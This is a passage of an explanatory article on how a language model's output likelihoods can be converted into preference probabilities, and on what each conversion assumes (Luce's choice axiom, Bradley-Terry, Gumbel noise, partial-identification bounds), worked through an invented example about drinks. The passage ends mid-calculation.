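# How a language model's likelihoods can be turned into preference probabilities, and what each way assumes

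## What a likelihood is and what a preference probability is

Given a prompt and the words so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The product of these probabilities for the words in a complete output is the output's likelihood, meaning its probability given the prompt. A preference probability is how often a person or model chooses one option over another when offered both. Several formulas compute preference probabilities from likelihoods. Each makes a different assumption about how the two are related, so they can give different answers even about which option is preferred.

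People convert likelihoods into preferences when they train models, test them and make everyday claims about what models like. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) uses, takes two responses to one prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts the model until a formula based on the two likelihoods agrees with the mark. Linguists test a model's grammar by checking which of two nearly identical sentences has the higher likelihood. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) sets out to justify this practice. Some bias benchmarks, such as the Chinese benchmark *McBE* (2025), treat a higher likelihood for a sentence as meaning that the model prefers it.

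### From token probabilities to a likelihood

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt x and an output y with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the likelihood is the product

p(y) = p(y₁ given x) × p(y₂ given x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ given x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule of probability, and it involves no approximation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through a small example in *N-gram Language Models*. Their model, trained on questions people asked a Berkeley restaurant guide, predicts each word from only the previous one. For "I want English food", it assigns probabilities of 0.25 to "I" as the first word, 0.33 to "want" after "I", 0.0011 to "English" after "want", 0.5 to "food" after "English", and 0.68 to the sentence ending after "food". The product is 0.000031. A large modern model bases each probability on all the preceding text, but the multiplication is the same.

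The final factor is the probability of the end token, a special symbol that closes the output. Jurafsky and Martin point out that without it, the probabilities of all one-word sentences would sum to one, as would those of all two-word sentences, and so on for every length. With it, the likelihoods of complete outputs of all lengths together sum to one. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines a language model as a distribution over complete strings. It distinguishes the probability of a string from its prefix probability, which is the chance that an output begins with that string. Dividing the string's probability by its prefix probability gives the probability of the end token after that string. If 5% of a model's outputs begin with "Coffee" and 4% consist of only "Coffee", the end token has a probability of 0.8 after that word.

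Most texts can be split into tokens in many ways ("coffee" might be one token, or "cof" followed by "fee"), and the model typically gives some probability to each split. The probability of the text is the sum over all of them. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) explains that this sum is usually infeasible to compute, because the number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. People normally report the likelihood of the default split instead.

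Since no factor exceeds one, adding tokens can only shrink the product or leave it unchanged. Two hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each give a product of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and even at 0.9 each, which would be very predictable text, the product is less than one in a billion. Computers eventually round such products to zero, so programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The sum is the log-likelihood, log p(y), where log is the natural logarithm throughout. It is zero for an output that is certain and negative for every other. As Li (2026) notes in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, differences between log-likelihoods are easy to interpret: a difference of zero means that two outputs are equally probable, and a difference of log 2, about 0.69, means one is twice as probable as the other.

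A tiny likelihood therefore doesn't mean that an output is bad, since every long output has one. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that has learned only from long sentences. The model will almost never write a short sentence, yet it may give a particular short sentence a higher likelihood than a particular long one. There are so many more long sentences than short ones that each long sentence gets very little probability, even when together they get nearly all of it.

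### Preference probability, odds and the logistic function

The preference probability, written P(a over b), is a number between 0 and 1. By definition, P(a over b) + P(b over a) = 1, so ties and refusals to choose are not allowed. The number depends on who is choosing as well as on the pair, and it can mislead when the chooser is a group. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, whose answers go into one dataset without their names. For many pairs of coffee temperatures, the pooled preference probability is close to one half, although neither annotator is close to indifferent.

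A preference probability is also easily confused with a share of pairs. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a test of Dutch language models for bias against LGBTQ+ people, reports a "preference rate", which is the share of sentence pairs in which the stereotypical sentence gets the higher score. For sentences about transgender people, one model's rate was 96.8%. The rate ignores how far apart the two scores are, so it would be the same whether the gaps were small or large. It therefore doesn't mean that the model would choose the stereotypical sentence 96.8% of the time in any one pair.

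The odds of a over b are P(a over b) divided by P(b over a). A preference probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, or three to one. The logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, is zero at indifference, and it changes sign when a and b swap places. To get back from log-odds to a probability, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Post-training*, write δ for the log-odds and P for P(a over b), and rearrange:

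e^δ = P / (1 − P)

e^δ = P × (1 + e^δ)

P = e^δ / (1 + e^δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ))

The last expression is the logistic function, usually written σ(δ). It turns any real number into a number between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is about 0.73, σ(3) is about 0.95, and σ(−1) is about 0.27. A given change in δ moves the probability most when δ is near zero and hardly at all when δ is far from zero.

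So far this is only algebra, and it holds for any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1. The next step adds an assumption. Jurafsky and Martin suppose that the chooser implicitly gives each option a score, z, and that δ is the difference z(a) − z(b). Odds then multiply along a chain. If a beats b at three to one and b beats c at three to one, a must beat c at nine to one, a preference probability of 0.9. Some choosers break this rule. If someone takes a over b, b over c and c over a, each three times in four, their preference probabilities are valid, but no set of scores reproduces them. Models' choices sometimes form cycles like this. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable.

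A log-likelihood is one number per output, so it could serve as the score z, as could a rating from a human judge or a separate model. Li defines agreement between a model's ranking and a human one for any score, and treats the log-likelihood averaged over tokens as one natural choice. Putting plain log-likelihoods into the logistic function gives the normalised likelihood ratio, p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)), which is the simplest conversion formula.

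### The drinks example

In an invented example, the prompt is "Suggest a drink", and the model's possible answers include "Coffee" and "A pot of green tea", with the likelihoods below. The reference model, used as a baseline, is the earlier model from which developers trained this one.

| Output | Tokens, end token included | Likelihood | Log-likelihood | Likelihood under the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
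| "Coffee" | 2 | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.08 |
| "A pot of green tea" | 6 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.005 |
| All other outputs together | varies | 0.95 | | 0.915 |

The model gives coffee four times the likelihood of tea, so the two log-likelihoods differ by log 4, about 1.39. What is the probability that this model prefers coffee to tea?

### What "prefers" can mean

On one reading, the model prefers coffee if it would produce "Coffee" more often than "A pot of green tea". The probabilities in the table are enough to decide this. In a thousand answers drawn at the model's probabilities, about 40 would be "Coffee", about 10 "A pot of green tea", and 950 something else.

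How often a model produces a response, however, depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether the response is correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of naming a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, but we would expect a model to produce "heart attack" more often because it is the more common phrase. The same effect can make a wrong response more likely than a correct one. In one of their cases, the prompt asked for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, and a short, generic email with only a few placeholders had a higher likelihood than one that followed the instruction.

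Hu and colleagues find a similar problem in tests of grammar, where a sentence's likelihood reflects both its form and how common its message is. "He went to the store herself" may be likelier than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people write about an unnamed "he" far more often than about anyone with a name as rare as Cordelia. A model can assign those likelihoods and still be sensitive to the grammatical error. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only sentences that carry nearly the same message, which sentences about coffee and green tea do not.

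"Prefers" can also mean that the model would pick coffee in a forced choice, where it sees both options. Wang and colleagues gave each model two tasks in random order. The model had to name its choice on the first line and then carry out that task, which was meant to measure something firmer than a stated opinion. Several models still strongly favoured one position in the list, so the researchers had to estimate that bias and remove it.

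Token probabilities can also determine the result of a forced choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) limits the model to a single token of output, so the ranking depends only on differences between the logits of the permitted tokens. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. But these are the probabilities of, for example, "A" and "B" after a prompt that lists both drinks, whereas the table gives the probabilities of two drink names after a prompt that lists neither. The same network computes both sets, but the laws of probability don't require any particular relationship between them.

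What a model is likely to write and what it prefers sometimes differ in practice. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, took low-scoring answers that models had written freely and offered each one to the model that wrote it, alongside the correct answer. All the reasoning models rejected their own wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the two can also agree. They let models write about anything, constructed questions that would call for similar texts, and found that nearly every model chose those questions over all other types. What a model writes unprompted therefore gives some indication of what it will pick, but how reliable that indication is has to be measured case by case.

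On the loosest reading, the model prefers whichever output better serves a goal we attribute to it. If that goal is to give the user a specific suggestion, the model might well prefer "A pot of green tea" to "Coffee", even though it writes "Coffee" four times as often. This conclusion depends on whether the model actually has that goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues. On this definition, a system is directed towards a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) to the extent that we can predict its behaviour well by assuming it is optimising that function. Their running example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not be after cheese. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random looks exactly like searching. Rajcic and Søgaard think problems of this kind can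 be fixed, and allow that the original definition may already cover some of them. They find it harder to say how specifically to describe the goal, which could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reaches the less pessimistic conclusion that behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal. This holds if the observer sees everything relevant and can design new environments, and if the agent maximises its utility perfectly and carries its goal over to each new environment without error. Having two likelihoods for a single prompt falls far short of these conditions.

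In the drinks example, the likelihoods do not determine either the forced choice or the attributed goal, and the other figures in the table do not all favor the same drink. Coffee has the higher likelihood, but it is four tokens shorter. The likelihood of coffee halved from the reference model to the present one, while the likelihood of tea doubled.

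## The normalised likelihood ratio and the assumption behind it

The normalised likelihood ratio sets the preference probability equal to a's share of the two likelihoods:

P(a over b) = p(a) / (p(a) + p(b))

Dividing the top and bottom by p(a) gives a second form, which uses the logistic function:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + p(b)/p(a)) = σ(log p(a) − log p(b))

In the drinks example, the first form gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80. The second gives σ(1.39), which is also 0.80. Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so the answer would still be 0.80 if both were a million times smaller.

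### What the ratio means in sampling

If we keep only "Coffee" and "A pot of green tea" from a thousand sampled answers, about 40 of the remaining 50 are "Coffee". The ratio is therefore the conditional probability that a sample is a, given that it is either a or b.

It is also the chance that a turns up before b if we keep sampling until one of them appears. "Coffee" can come up on the first draw, with probability 0.04, or on the second after one draw of something else, with probability 0.95 × 0.04, and so on. The total is

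0.04 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.04 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.80.

We would need 20 draws on average to get one of the two drinks. For two outputs with likelihoods of 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ each, we would need about 10⁶⁰. Nobody could make that many draws, but the ratio of their likelihoods still has a definite value.

The same formula applies to things that have no preferences, such as a fair die, which shows a six before it shows a one or a two with probability 1/3. To read 0.80 as a preference probability, we need a reason to think that a model offered only coffee and tea would pick them in the same proportion as it writes them when it could write anything.

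### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an assumption that links choices from different menus. Write P(a from S) for the probability of choosing a from the menu S, and P(R from S) for the probability that the choice from S is one of the options in a smaller menu R. Luce's choice axiom is that, for every option a in R,

P(a from S) = P(R from S) × P(a from R).

The assumption is that choosing a from the whole menu is as likely as first narrowing the menu to R and then choosing a from R. The odds between two options are therefore the same on every menu that contains both, which is why economists call the assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives.

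The formula now follows in four steps:

1. Let S be the menu of all outputs, and treat sampling as choosing from it. Then P(a from S) = p(a) and P(b from S) = p(b).
2. Let R contain only a and b. Then P(R from S) = p(a) + p(b), and P(a from R) is the preference probability P(a over b).
3. Put these into the axiom: p(a) = (p(a) + p(b)) × P(a over b).
4. Divide both sides by p(a) + p(b).

For the drinks, step 3 reads 0.04 = 0.05 × P(a over b), and 0.80 is the only solution.

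The result depends mostly on the axiom. When the menu shrinks to two drinks, the axiom divides the 0.95 probability of all the other outputs four to one, so coffee gains 0.76 and tea gains 0.19. If we assumed only that neither drink loses probability, coffee could have any probability from 0.04 to 0.99. The four-to-one split is hardest to defend when the other outputs include near-duplicates of one drink, such as "Green tea".

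A program that samples from the model and discards every answer except the two drinks obeys the axiom automatically. A forced choice uses a different prompt, so the odds need not be four to one, and the axiom is an empirical hypothesis. We can't test it with the likelihoods in the table, because they describe choices from a single menu.

Luce also proved a more general theorem, which Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates. Choices satisfy the axiom exactly when we can give each option a positive number v such that, on every menu,

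P(a from S) = v(a) / (the sum of v over all options in S).

The choice probabilities determine these numbers up to a common multiplier. One direction of the proof follows from cancelling the sums. For the other, we set v(a) to the probability of choosing a from the largest menu and repeat the four steps with R as any smaller menu. A language model's likelihoods can therefore serve directly as v.

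Yellott assumes that no choice probability is exactly zero or one. A language model's probabilities normally meet this condition, because the softmax function that produces them never returns an exact zero. Many sampling programs violate it by setting the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero. The classical theorems also require choices from every menu or from every pair, which real datasets seldom contain. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) gives the conditions for any collection of menus and allows probabilities of zero.

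### The Bradley-Terry model

For menus of two, Luce's formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a positive strength s, and

P(a over b) = s(a) / (s(a) + s(b)).

The normalised likelihood ratio is the Bradley-Terry model with likelihoods as strengths. In the lecture slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo calls the Bradley-Terry model and its extension to rankings the workhorse of machine learning from preferences.

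The Bradley-Terry model alone is a weaker assumption than the normalised likelihood ratio, because it requires only that some set of positive strengths fits the choices. If the strengths were the squared likelihoods, for example, the preference probability for coffee would be 0.0016 / 0.0017, or 0.94. A language model that chose coffee 94% of the time could fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and still contradict the normalised likelihood ratio. The choice axiom rules this out only if we also assume that sampling is choosing, because the choices from the full menu then fix the strengths. Showing that a language model's pairwise choices fit a Bradley-Terry model is therefore not enough to show that its likelihoods are the strengths.

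The Plackett-Luce model extends Luce's formula to rankings. The chooser picks first place from all the options, second place from those that remain, and so on, using the same formula each time. Sampling repeatedly from a language model produces such rankings if we list the outputs in the order they first appear, and "Coffee" will rank above "A pot of green tea" in 80% of these lists. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, also begin with rankings that vary at random, and they derive the choice axiom from an independence condition on the rankings instead of assuming it.

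### Log-likelihood plus random noise

The choice axiom constrains how often a chooser picks each option, but it does not explain why the choices vary. Random utility models, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927, attribute the variation to random changes in utility. On each occasion, each option's utility is a fixed value plus random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility. In the version that Yellott studies, the noise for each option is drawn independently from the same distribution.

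We get the normalised likelihood ratio if the fixed part is the log-likelihood and the noise G has a Gumbel distribution, which Yellott calls the double exponential. The probability that G is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). To see why this gives the ratio, we can define T = e^(−G). T is greater than t exactly when G is less than −log t, which has probability e^(−t). So T has an exponential distribution, like the waiting time for an event that occurs at a constant average rate.

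The chooser picks a over b when

log p(a) + G(a) > log p(b) + G(b).

Taking exponentials of both sides and inverting them turns this into

T(a)/p(a) < T(b)/p(b).

Each side is now a waiting time, with rate p(a) on the left and p(b) on the right. We can picture two alarm clocks that ring at random moments, the coffee clock after 25 minutes on average and the tea clock after 100. The chooser takes the drink whose clock rings first. The probability density for the coffee clock to ring at time t, with the tea clock still silent, is p(a)e^(−p(a)t) × e^(−p(b)t). Integrating this over all t gives the probability of choosing coffee, which is p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)), or 0.80.

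If every possible output has its own clock, the same calculation gives p(a) divided by the sum of all likelihoods. That sum is one, so this chooser picks each output exactly as often as the model would produce it. Removing the other clocks doesn't affect the remaining two, so the odds between coffee and tea stay at four to one. Matching the model's sampling also fixes the size of the noise, because with a wider spread the chooser would pick unlikely outputs more often than the model produces them.

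Yellott credits Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley with discovering that Gumbel noise yields the choice axiom. Other noise also works for choices between two options, because the axiom then requires only that the difference between the two noise terms follow a logistic distribution. Several kinds of noise have this property, including the Gumbel distribution flipped left to right and a distribution from the mathematician R. G. Laha. But Yellott proved that if the axiom is to hold for a set of three or more options and every smaller set drawn from it, the noise must be Gumbel.

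The shape of the noise would be hard to establish from pairwise choices. Normal noise with the same variance would give coffee a preference probability of 0.78 instead of 0.80. Luce had already noted that the two kinds of noise lead to almost identical predictions for pairs.

Yellott also found a more intuitive condition that leads to the axiom. Suppose someone chooses one item from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then from ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. When there are ten copies of a drink, only the copy with the highest noise term can be chosen. For Gumbel noise, the maximum of ten terms has the same distribution as a single term, shifted up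 by log 10, so every drink gains the same amount. If the noise had an upper limit, the highest noise term for each drink would approach that limit as the number of copies grew, and the chance of choosing the drink with the highest fixed utility would approach 1.

This condition is easier to accept than the choice axiom, but it applies only to menus in which every option has the same number of copies. A language model's possible outputs don't form such a menu, since there may be many more ways to suggest tea than to suggest coffee.

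Whether the axiom holds can also depend on whether we ask for the best or the worst option. Suppose the same person names their least favourite of three drinks by picking the one with the lowest utility at that moment. Luce proved that their choices of best and worst cannot then both satisfy the axiom unless all three drinks are equally likely to be chosen. Yellott explained that picking the lowest utility reverses the sign of the noise, and the distribution of the reversed noise is not Gumbel. Both sets of choices can satisfy the axiom if the person reverses only the fixed part of each utility and leaves the noise unchanged.

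### Recovering a distribution from choices

All these derivations begin with a distribution over outputs and end with choices. Developers who train models on human feedback have to go the other way, because they see only the choices. Dumoulin and colleagues suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution, p*, and prefers a to b with probability p*(a)/(p*(a) + p*(b)). The developers fit a reward function r, which gives each output a score, so that σ(r(a) − r(b)) predicts the annotator's choices as well as possible. Theorem 1 of the paper is that, if every pair has some chance of coming up, the best fit is

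r(y) = log p*(y) + a constant.

The fit is perfect when the predicted preference probability equals the true one for every pair. The log-odds are then equal too, so r(a) − r(b) = log p*(a) − log p*(b), which rearranges to r(a) − log p*(a) = r(b) − log p*(b). Since this is true of any two outputs, r and log p* differ by the same amount everywhere. If an annotator chose coffee over tea 80% of the time, the fitted rewards would differ by 1.39, but they could be 1.39 and 0 or 101.39 and 100, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the predictions.

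The constant disappears if the developers use a language model's log-likelihood as the reward. The model's likelihoods and the annotator's distribution both sum to one, so a perfect fit makes them equal. For a model trained this way, the normalised likelihood ratio gives the annotator's preference probabilities by construction.

Dumoulin and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation. They drew 32,768 pairwise choices from an invented distribution with two peaks, and a small neural network trained on those choices recovered its shape. In practice, developers have far less data relative to the number of possible outputs, and training may not find the best fit. The theorem also assumes that the choices follow the rule for a single distribution. When Dumoulin and colleagues pooled the choices of their two simulated coffee drinkers, the fitted model favoured lukewarm coffee, which neither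 of them liked. The theorem also does not apply to a model that has only learned to predict text, because its likelihoods were never fitted to anyone's choices. They need not match anyone's preference distribution, including the model's own.

*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, by Sanborn and Griffiths, shows that human choices can also be used to draw samples from such a distribution. Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms draw samples by moving step by step from one item to another. In one version, the algorithm proposes a new item and accepts it with a probability equal to the new item's share of the two items' total probability. This is the normalised ratio again, so Sanborn and Griffiths had people, rather than a computer, decide whether to accept the new item.

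In one experiment, volunteers were trained to tell fish-farm fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from ocean fish, whose heights were spread evenly. Each volunteer then saw two fish at a time and chose the one they thought came from the farm. The chosen fish was then paired with a new one. If people choose by the normalised likelihood ratio, the heights of the chosen fish will eventually match the spread of heights the volunteer expects of farm fish. For the 40 volunteers in the analysis, the average heights matched the training well, but the heights tended to be too spread out.

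The match in average height supports the ratio less than it appears to. Sanborn and Griffiths show that people could also be choosing by a ratio of probabilities raised to a fixed power. For a bell curve, the power would change the spread of the heights but not their average. The excess spread could therefore mean that people chose less decisively than the plain ratio implies, although they note that errors in judging height could also have caused it.

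Bayes' rule gives one reason a person might choose by the ratio. Suppose that one of two fish is from the farm, that each is equally likely to be the one, and that the two would be equally common elsewhere. The ratio is then the probability that the first fish is the farm fish. Someone who picks the first fish with this probability chooses by the ratio, whereas someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would always pick the more probable fish. Applied to the drinks, this argument makes 0.80 the probability that "Coffee" came from the model and the tea answer came from elsewhere. That is a belief about where a text came from, which is different from a preference for coffee.

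### Separating preference from utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, reach the same formula without mentioning menus or noise. They compare two answers to one prompt that differ in attitude, such as a restaurant review that praises the food and service and one that complains about them. They assume that each answer's likelihood is the product of two probabilities. The first, which they call utility, is the chance that the model produces a coherent answer that fits the task. This has nothing to do with the utilities of a random utility model. The second is the model's preference for one attitude over the other. Writing u for utility and q for preference,

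p(a) = u × q(a) and p(b) = u × q(b), with q(a) + q(b) = 1.

Dividing one equation by the other cancels u, so q(a)/q(b) = p(a)/p(b), and the log-odds of the preference are the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Adding the equations gives u = p(a) + p(b), so q(a) = p(a)/(p(a) + p(b)), which is the normalised likelihood ratio. For the drinks, u is 0.05 and the preferences are 0.80 and 0.20.

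Any two positive likelihoods fit these equations, since we can always take u to be their sum. The assumption is that both answers have the same u, which means that everything that makes one likelier than the other counts as preference. This is plausible for two reviews that differ only in attitude. It is less plausible for "Coffee" and "A pot of green tea", which also differ in length and in how common the wording is. If "Coffee" were twice as likely only because it is a more usual way to answer, the method would still give it a preference probability of 0.67.

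The value of u is also hard to take literally here, because it would mean that the model gives a suitable answer only 5% of the time, when many of its other answers are good drinks too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two likelihoods typically add up to less than one because the pair contains only two of the possible answers. This does not affect the ratio, because u cancels out. But to predict a forced choice from the ratio, we would still have to assume that the model picks each option with probability q.

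### The assumptions

1. **Sampling is choosing.** The likelihood p(y) is the probability that the model chooses y from the menu of all outputs.
2. **The choice axiom holds.** The odds between a and b are the same on the menu of two as on the menu of all outputs. Together with assumption 1, this gives the formula.
3. **Utility is log-likelihood plus Gumbel noise.** The noise is independent from option to option, has the standard spread and does not depend on the menu. This implies both assumptions 1 and 2.
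4. **The annotator chooses by the ratio for a single implicit preference distribution.** Theorem 1 needs this, along with a perfect fit and some chance of seeing every pair. For the likelihoods to equal that distribution, the developers must also use the model's log-likelihood as the reward.
5. **The chooser is judging where an item came from.** Either item is equally likely to be the one from the category, both are equally common elsewhere, and the chooser picks each with the probability that it is the right one.
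6. **Both outputs have the same utility term.** Whatever difference in likelihood remains between them is due to preference.

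## Why likelihoods alone do not fix the preference probability

The choice axiom gives coffee a preference probability of 0.80, but we could reject the axiom without contradicting the table of likelihoods. The likelihoods describe choices among all outputs, while a comparison is a choice between two. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that even perfect knowledge of the available data would not determine the answer. We already know the likelihoods exactly, so drawing more samples wouldn't help.

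*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) surveys an approach to such problems. The researcher begins with the weakest assumptions, finds every answer that fits both them and the data, and reports how far each further assumption narrows the range. This shows how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from the assumptions. Molinari quotes Koopmans and Reiersol's 1950 warning against choosing assumptions because they produce a definite answer.

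### Bounds from random rankings

Suppose a language model behaves as if, for each answer, it drew a random ranking of all possible outputs and wrote the top one. (A length limit keeps the number of outputs finite.) Offered only coffee and tea, it would draw a ranking in the same way and pick whichever drink ranked higher. Every random utility model without ties works like this, because the utilities on any one occasion put the outputs in some order. This holds for any distribution of the noise, including those where the noise terms for different outputs depend on one another.

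We can sort the rankings by what is at the top:

- Output a is at the top with probability p(a), and a is then always above b.
- Output b is at the top with probability p(b), and a is then always below b.
- Some other output is at the top with probability 1 − p(a) − p(b), and a can be above or below b.

Let t be the share of rankings in the last group that put a above b. Then

P(a over b) = p(a) + t × (1 − p(a) − p(b)).

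Since t can be anything from 0 to 1,

p(a) ≤ P(a over b) ≤ 1 − p(b).

These bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is possible. We can swap a and b in as many as we like of the rankings that have some other output at the top. These swaps can move t anywhere from 0 to 1 without changing which output is at the top, so the likelihood of every output stays the same. Knowing the likelihoods of all the other drinks therefore doesn't narrow the interval.

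For the drinks, the formula is 0.04 + 0.95t, which gives an interval from 0.04 to 0.99. This interval assumes only that neither drink loses probability when the menu shrinks, a property economists call regularity. Random rankings imply regularity because the top item of a ranking stays at the top when we delete other items. The choice axiom also assumes that t is 0.80, so coffee beats tea four to one even when the model would otherwise have written something else.

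### Three choosers with the same likelihoods

Imagine that Ana, Ben and Cara all suggest drinks with the likelihoods in the table, and that their likelihoods for every other drink match too. All three suggest water most often. They differ only in how they rank coffee and tea when another drink comes first.

| Chooser | How often coffee is above tea when another drink comes first | Preference probability for coffee |
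|---|---|---|
| Ana | Never | 0.04 |
| Ben | Four times in five | 0.04 + 0.76 = 0.80 |
| Cara | Always | 0.04 + 0.95 = 0.99 |

Ana might suggest water because she thinks people drink too much caffeine, so her next choice would be green tea. She would pick tea over coffee in 96% of comparisons, even though she suggests coffee four times as often. Cara might suggest water because it is quick, so her next choice would be coffee, since a cup of coffee is quicker to make than a pot of tea. Ben's lower choices follow the same odds as his first choices. We could not tell the three apart from their suggestions alone, however many we recorded.

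The bounds show which output the chooser prefers only if one of the two has a likelihood above one half, as can happen with closed questions. If a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.70 and "No" with probability 0.25, the preference probability for "Yes" lies between 0.70 and 0.75, and the normalised likelihood ratio is 0.74. The width of the interval, 0.05, is the probability that the model writes something else, so the choice axiom adds very little to the bounds.

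For two paragraph-length responses with likelihoods of 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ each, the interval of possible preference probabilities differs from the full range of 0 to 1 by an amount far too small to measure. Any preference probability we compute for such a pair comes almost entirely from the formula's assumptions, even though the likelihoods are exact.

Even the wide interval holds only if the rankings are the same for both menus. Molinari describes models of limited attention, in which a chooser notices only some of the options and removing one option can make another less popular. A language model could also rank drinks differently after a prompt that names two of them. If so, its forced-choice probabilities could fall outside the interval.

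### Evidence from other menus

The bounds are a small case of a general method from Manski (2007), in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*. The method uses choices from some menus to predict choices from a menu that nobody has yet faced. Manski treats each possible ranking as a type of person and assumes that a person's type has no connection with the menu they receive. As Molinari sets it out, the calculation has three parts:

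1. Give each type k an unknown share of the population, θₖ. The shares are not negative and sum to one.
2. For every option on every observed menu, require the shares of the types that would choose it to add up to the observed frequency.
3. For an option on the new menu, add up the shares of the types that would choose it there. Find the smallest and largest totals that the requirements allow.

All the requirements are linear in the shares, so a linear program can find both totals. Every value between them is also possible, because a mixture of two populations that fit the data fits it as well. *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2019) uses this argument to extend the method to consumer spending, with budgets in place of menus.

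Choices from a second menu can narrow the range. Suppose that half of a chooser's suggestions are "Water", and that when water is unavailable the chooser picks coffee 30% of the time, tea 5% and something else 65%. Coffee must then rank above tea in at least 30% of rankings and below it in at least 5%, so the interval for the preference probability shrinks from 0.04–0.99 to 0.30–0.95.

These figures have to come from actual choices. If we deleted "Water" from a language model's outputs and rescaled the remaining likelihoods, coffee would get 0.08 and tea 0.02, but this would only apply the choice axiom again. A prompt such as "Suggest a drink other than water" could provide real evidence if the new wording changed only the menu.

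Choices from every possible menu would include the comparison of coffee with tea, and so would settle its preference probability. They would not always settle the rankings behind it. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, show that with four or more options, different distributions of rankings can produce identical choices from every menu. Consider two groups of people, each split evenly between two rankings:

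| Group | Half the people rank | The other half rank |
|---|---|---|
| North | coffee, tea, water, juice | tea, coffee, juice, water |
| South | coffee, tea, juice, water | tea, coffee, water, juice |

In both the North and the South, half the people prefer coffee to tea and half prefer water to juice. Everyone prefers either hot drink to either cold one. The two groups therefore choose in the same proportions from every menu, but people who prefer coffee to tea also prefer water to juice in the North and juice to water in the South.

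Sher and colleagues note that researchers can remove this ambiguity by having the same person choose from several menus. In this example, they would ask each coffee lover to choose between water and juice. It is less clear how to do this with a language model. Separate samples may correspond to different rankings, and if we ask both questions in one conversation, the first answer becomes part of the prompt for the second.

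### Menus that depend on the chooser

Manski's assumption that menus are unrelated to preferences often fails. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a food delivery platform with a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria. Half the customers prefer the sushi restaurant and half prefer the pizzeria. A second, expensive sushi restaurant then joins. The platform shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers, but nobody orders from it.

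The expensive sushi restaurant doesn't change anyone's choice, and half of all customers would choose the original one from either menu. But sushi lovers mostly saw the menu with the expensive restaurant, and pizza lovers mostly saw the menu without it. The original therefore gets 90% of the orders from customers who see the expensive restaurant and 10% from those who don't. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the expensive restaurant makes the original look like good value.

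Wang proves that any pattern of choices can arise in this way from people with fixed rankings. The proof supposes that everyone who chose an option ranks that option first, which reproduces any data if the menus can depend on the rankings. Choices alone therefore can't refute the hypothesis that people follow rankings, but they still put limits on the preference probability:

- It is at least the share of all observations in which someone chose a from a menu that also contained b.
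- It is at most one minus the share in which someone chose b from a menu that also contained a.

When everyone sees the full menu, these limits are again p(a) and 1 − p(b). On the delivery platform, equal numbers of customers see each menu, so the lower limit for sushi over pizza is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The upper limit is also 0.5. The preference probability is known exactly because every customer could choose either restaurant and nobody chose the third.

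Usually the limits are further apart, and Wang shows how data from several places can close the gap. Suppose an app sometimes offers customers only coffee and tea. Wang's method assumes that the chance of receiving this menu depends only on which drink the customer would choose from it, and is the same everywhere. Call the chance g for customers who would choose coffee and h for those who would choose tea. In one city, 40% of all customers receive the menu and choose coffee, and 5% receive it and choose tea. In another, the figures are 20% and 15%. Dividing by g and h gives the true shares of coffee and tea lovers, which must sum to one in each city:

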